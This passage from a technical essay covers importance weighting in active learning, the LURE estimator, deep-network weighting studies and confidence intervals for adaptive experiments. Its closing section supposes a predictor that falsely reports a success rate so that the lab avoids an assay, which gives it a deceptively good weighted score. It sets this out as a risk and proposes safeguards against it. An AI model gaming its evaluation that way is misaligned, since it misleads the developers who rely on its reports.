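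A small chance of selection is enough in principle to correct the bias, but it may require many more labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every point has at least a probability $d_{\min}$ of being selected, weighted active learning needs at most $2/d_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. With a floor of 10%, this worst-case bound is 200 times as many. But their own selection rule, which sets a point's probability by how much the still-plausible models disagree about it, needed substantially fewer labels than random sampling in all their experiments.

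### Drawing from a pool without replacement

Many laboratories choose from a fixed list of candidates, such as 10,000 molecules, and measure each one at most once. The simple weights then no longer remove the bias. With $N$ candidates, they multiply the loss on the $m$-th draw by $1/(N d_m)$, where $d_m$ is the chance of drawing that candidate from those still available. Candidates already measured can't be drawn again, so the average weighted loss on a later draw leaves out their losses. In a pool of four where every loss is 1, the weighted loss would average 1 on the first draw and only 0.75 on the second. In a large pool measured to the end, the simple estimate would be only about half the true average.

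Farquhar and colleagues fix this in two steps. Their "plain" estimator adds the losses already measured back into each later term, which makes every term correct on average. But it gives early draws more weight than late ones, even if the selector chooses uniformly. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE, removes that imbalance. For $M$ measured candidates, it multiplies the $m$-th loss by

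$$v_m = 1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,d_m}-1\right)$$

and then takes the ordinary average. The fraction $1/(N-m+1)$ is the chance that a uniform draw would have given the same candidate, so the term in brackets compares the selector with a uniform one.

Suppose a laboratory measures two candidates from a pool of four. The selector draws the first with probability 0.4 and the second, from the remaining three, with probability 0.2. The LURE weights are

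$$v_1=1+\tfrac23\left(\tfrac{1}{4\times0.4}-1\right)=0.75,\qquad v_2=1+\tfrac22\left(\tfrac{1}{3\times0.2}-1\right)=1.67 .$$

The first candidate's selection probability was above the 0.25 it would have had under uniform selection, so it gets less weight. The second candidate's was below its uniform probability of 0.33, so it gets more weight. The table compares these weights with the alternatives.

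| Method | Weights for draws at 0.4 and 0.2 | Weights for uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.63 and 1.25 | 1 and 0.75 |
| Plain | 0.88 and 1.25 | 1.25 and 0.75 |
| LURE | 0.75 and 1.67 | 1 and 1 |

LURE weights also all become 1 once the laboratory has measured the whole pool, as they should.

Weighting can also make an estimate less noisy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the selector drew candidates with probabilities proportional to their losses, LURE would give the pool's exact average loss after any number of draws. Nobody knows the losses beforehand, but a selector that favours uncertain experiments comes closer to this ideal than one that favours easy ones, provided the predictor's uncertainty is roughly right.

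### Why the correction can make a neural network worse

Weights change what a model finally learns only if it has to compromise between examples. The predictor that fits a single success rate to both assays must compromise. When A runs nine times in ten, weights that restore an even split bring its estimate back from 0.915 to 0.775. A predictor flexible enough to fit each assay separately converges to 0.95 for A and 0.6 for B, with or without the weights.

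The experiments of Farquhar and colleagues follow this pattern. In one, they fitted a straight line to curved data. The selector favoured points far from those already labelled, so it oversampled a cluster that held just 5 of the pool's 101 points. The unweighted line leaned toward that cluster, while the weighted lines nearly matched the line fitted to the whole pool. Across 1,000 runs, weighting lowered the test loss, almost to the best achievable level even with few labels.

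They then trained an image classifier with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits. To make the task realistic, they used 100 times as many zeros as nines and gave random labels to 10% of the training images. The selector started with 10 labels and added one at a time. When they estimated the loss of a fixed network, weighting removed the bias, and the estimates were no noisier than the unweighted ones. But the networks they trained with weights did slightly worse on test data, in both loss and accuracy. On pictures of clothing, on balanced digits and with a different method of estimating uncertainty, training with weights either made no difference or made the networks slightly worse.

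They explain this by two opposing biases. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its training loss too low. Selecting hard examples makes the training loss too high. For the straight line, overfitting was small and the selection bias dominated. For the digits, the two biases were about equal, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias with nothing to offset it. For the clothing images, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so the correction hardly mattered.

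The cancellation depends on a selector that favours hard examples. If a retraining loop has drifted toward easy ones, selection and overfitting both make the training loss too low. The argument for leaving the selection bias alone then no longer applies, though weighting still might not improve a large network.

Other research suggests that it often wouldn't. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with relative weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early on, but their effect had mostly vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. Even extreme weights therefore changed the predictions no more than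 a different starting point did. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases.

A network that can classify every training example correctly doesn't have to get some wrong to get others right, whatever their weights. Penalising large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but the result then depended on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to selection probabilities. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades.

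Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms this. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the tests and found similar results. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Ordinary training separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weights, the network made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both methods end at the same solution, so weighting helps only if developers stop training early.

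In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025), weighting the training tasks toward an even spread gave small improvements when the test tasks were very different from them, and almost none in one setting. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies a case where weighting can still matter because developers retrain only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit all the training data.

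Developers of large language models widely weight training examples, as the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes, but usually for purposes other than correcting selection bias. For example, *DataFlex* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to examples with a high loss and reports faster convergence. If a selector already favours hard experiments, this method would add to the imbalance.

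Most of these tests involve data that a network can fit perfectly. No predictor can perfectly fit repeated runs of assay B, because identical inputs give both successes and failures, so weights might keep more of their influence there. I know of no test that settles this for a large predictor trained in a loop.

Weighting also can't add information. If B makes up 10 of a laboratory's 100 runs, weighting makes those runs count as 50, but the standard error of B's estimated success rate is still 0.15, compared with 0.07 for 50 real runs. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) argues that every active-learning strategy must leave some regions thinly sampled, and that a different model that depends on those regions would learn more from a random sample. Data that one predictor helped select may therefore suit its successor badly, especially if developers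 change the architecture.

### Estimates and intervals after adaptive sampling

Researchers often want a success rate and a measure of its uncertainty. In the three-round example, assays D and E both succeed half the time, and the sample mean is too low for each. Suppose the laboratory now gives the third run to the leading assay nine times in ten, still choosing D if they tie, and to the other assay one time in ten.

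Inverse-probability weighting averages D's first result with its weighted result from the third run, which counts as zero if D isn't chosen for that run. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. If D fails first and E succeeds, D has only a 10% chance of getting the third run. A success on that run counts as ten, so D's estimated success rate is (0 + 10)/2, or 500%.

The augmented estimator reduces this noise by starting from a guess $\hat m_t$ that uses only earlier data, and weighting only the error in the guess:

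$$\hat\Gamma_t=\hat m_t+\frac{Q_t}{d_t}\,\big(y_t-\hat m_t\big).$$

It is right on average no matter how bad the guess is, and a good guess makes it less noisy. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) uses a weighted average of these terms, giving less weight to rounds in which the option had a small chance of selection. In the simplest version, each round's weight is proportional to $\sqrt{d_t}$, which makes every round contribute about equally to the variance. The table shows the results for D, and its last two rows use a guess of 0.5.

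| Estimator | Average estimate (truth 0.5) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.450 | 0.40 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 0.500 | 0.65 |
| Augmented | 0.500 | 0.52 |
| Augmented, with adaptive weights | 0.469 | 0.41 |

The adaptive weights bring back some bias but make the estimate much less noisy. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, this bias disappears as the experiment gets longer.

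Their main concern is confidence intervals. An ordinary 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell-shaped curve with a predictable width. In their example, a selector chooses two identical treatments equally often for the first half of an experiment, then gives 90% of the samples in the second half to whichever did better. Inverse-probability weighting removes the sample mean's downward bias, but the width of a treatment's curve now depends on whether it happened to do better in the first half. The second half's contribution to the estimate has a standard deviation three times as large for the treatment that fell behind as for the one that got ahead. The overall distribution is therefore a mix of a narrow curve and a wide one, with heavier tails than the ordinary interval allows for. Setting a minimum selection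 probability doesn't solve this, because the probabilities can still settle at different values in different runs.

Hadad and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with three treatments and up to 100,000 rounds. When the treatments were equally good or nearly so, ordinary confidence intervals around the sample mean contained the true value far less often than they should have. Intervals based on the adaptively weighted estimator contained it about as often as they should have, even when one treatment was so much worse that it received only about 50 samples. The augmented estimator without adaptive weights had large errors and wide intervals.

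The method requires known selection probabilities that don't shrink too fast. A laboratory that never recorded them can use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid under any selection rule and at any stopping time. These were often wide in the simulations, and they require a known limit on how much results can vary, which is easy to give when each result is a success or a failure. A laboratory that needs only a single best estimate may do better with the plain sample mean, which often had the smaller error, especially when the treatments differed a lot.

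These results assume that the underlying success rates stay the same, which may not be true in a laboratory whose reagents change over several months. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments*, drop this assumption by treating every possible result as fixed and only the selection as random. Their theory also allows $\hat m_t$ to come from any machine-learning model, so a laboratory could use its own predictor. Every selection probability must still be above zero. Their intervals are valid if the probabilities don't shrink too fast and either stabilize or depend only on fairly recent results. A selector that keeps reacting to its entire history may meet neither of the last two conditions.

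### Safeguards and their costs

A laboratory that wants to use these corrections has to plan for them before its first experiment. The table lists the main steps and shows whether a predictor could still lower its measured loss by steering the laboratory toward easy experiments.

| Step | Cost | Does steering still lower the measured loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose partly at random | Some runs go to experiments the selector ranks lower | Yes, unless the random share is large |
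| Keep a floor under every probability | Occasional runs of dull or expensive experiments | Yes, unless the floor is high |
| Log each probability | Almost nothing | Yes, until someone uses the log to weight the scores |
| Weight the scores | Noisier scores | Not on average |
| Score on a uniformly sampled test set | Runs that can't go into training | No |

Randomisation is easy to add to an existing selector. The selector can choose a candidate uniformly at random one time in ten and otherwise take the top-ranked one, or it can turn its ranking scores into probabilities. With the first method, no LURE weight can exceed 10. A smaller random share would use fewer runs on random choices but allow larger weights. If an experiment is too dangerous to run, the laboratory should exclude it openly, and its estimates will then cover only the remaining experiments.

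The software has to log the selection probability at the moment of choice, and that probability has to account for any rule a person might use to override the choice. For a batch of 25, the software can draw the candidates one at a time and log each draw. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a proposal for systems that respond to an operator's mental state, also lists random selection and logged probabilities as requirements for testing a new policy on old data.

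Farquhar and colleagues recommend weighting most strongly for evaluation, where overfitting is no longer an issue and the correction usually helps. But weighted scores can still mislead a laboratory that compares models over short periods. Suppose a predictor falsely reports 0.96 for B, which leads the selector to run A nine times in ten. Over many runs, its weighted score would be worse than an honest predictor's. Over ten runs, though, there is a 35% chance that B never runs, and in those cases the weighted loss averages only 0.11 nats, far below the honest predictor's 0.436. Developers who kept the best-scoring of several models after ten runs each could easily pick this one.

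A uniformly sampled test set avoids the problem, because no predictor's report affects which experiments are in it. It also needs fewer runs. For an honest predictor, 100 test runs split at random between A and B measure the average loss as precisely as about 410 weighted runs from a selector that picks A nine times in ten. The laboratory should draw the test set from the whole pool before the first round, since later draws would miss the candidates the selector had already taken.

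The test set removes the predictor's incentive to influence which experiments count toward its score, but its reports still affect what later versions learn. If developers kept whichever predictor led to the best test scores several rounds later, they would still be rewarding influence over the training data. They would favour predictors whose influence led to data that reduce errors across the whole pool, so they would tend not to keep one that kept the laboratory away from B.
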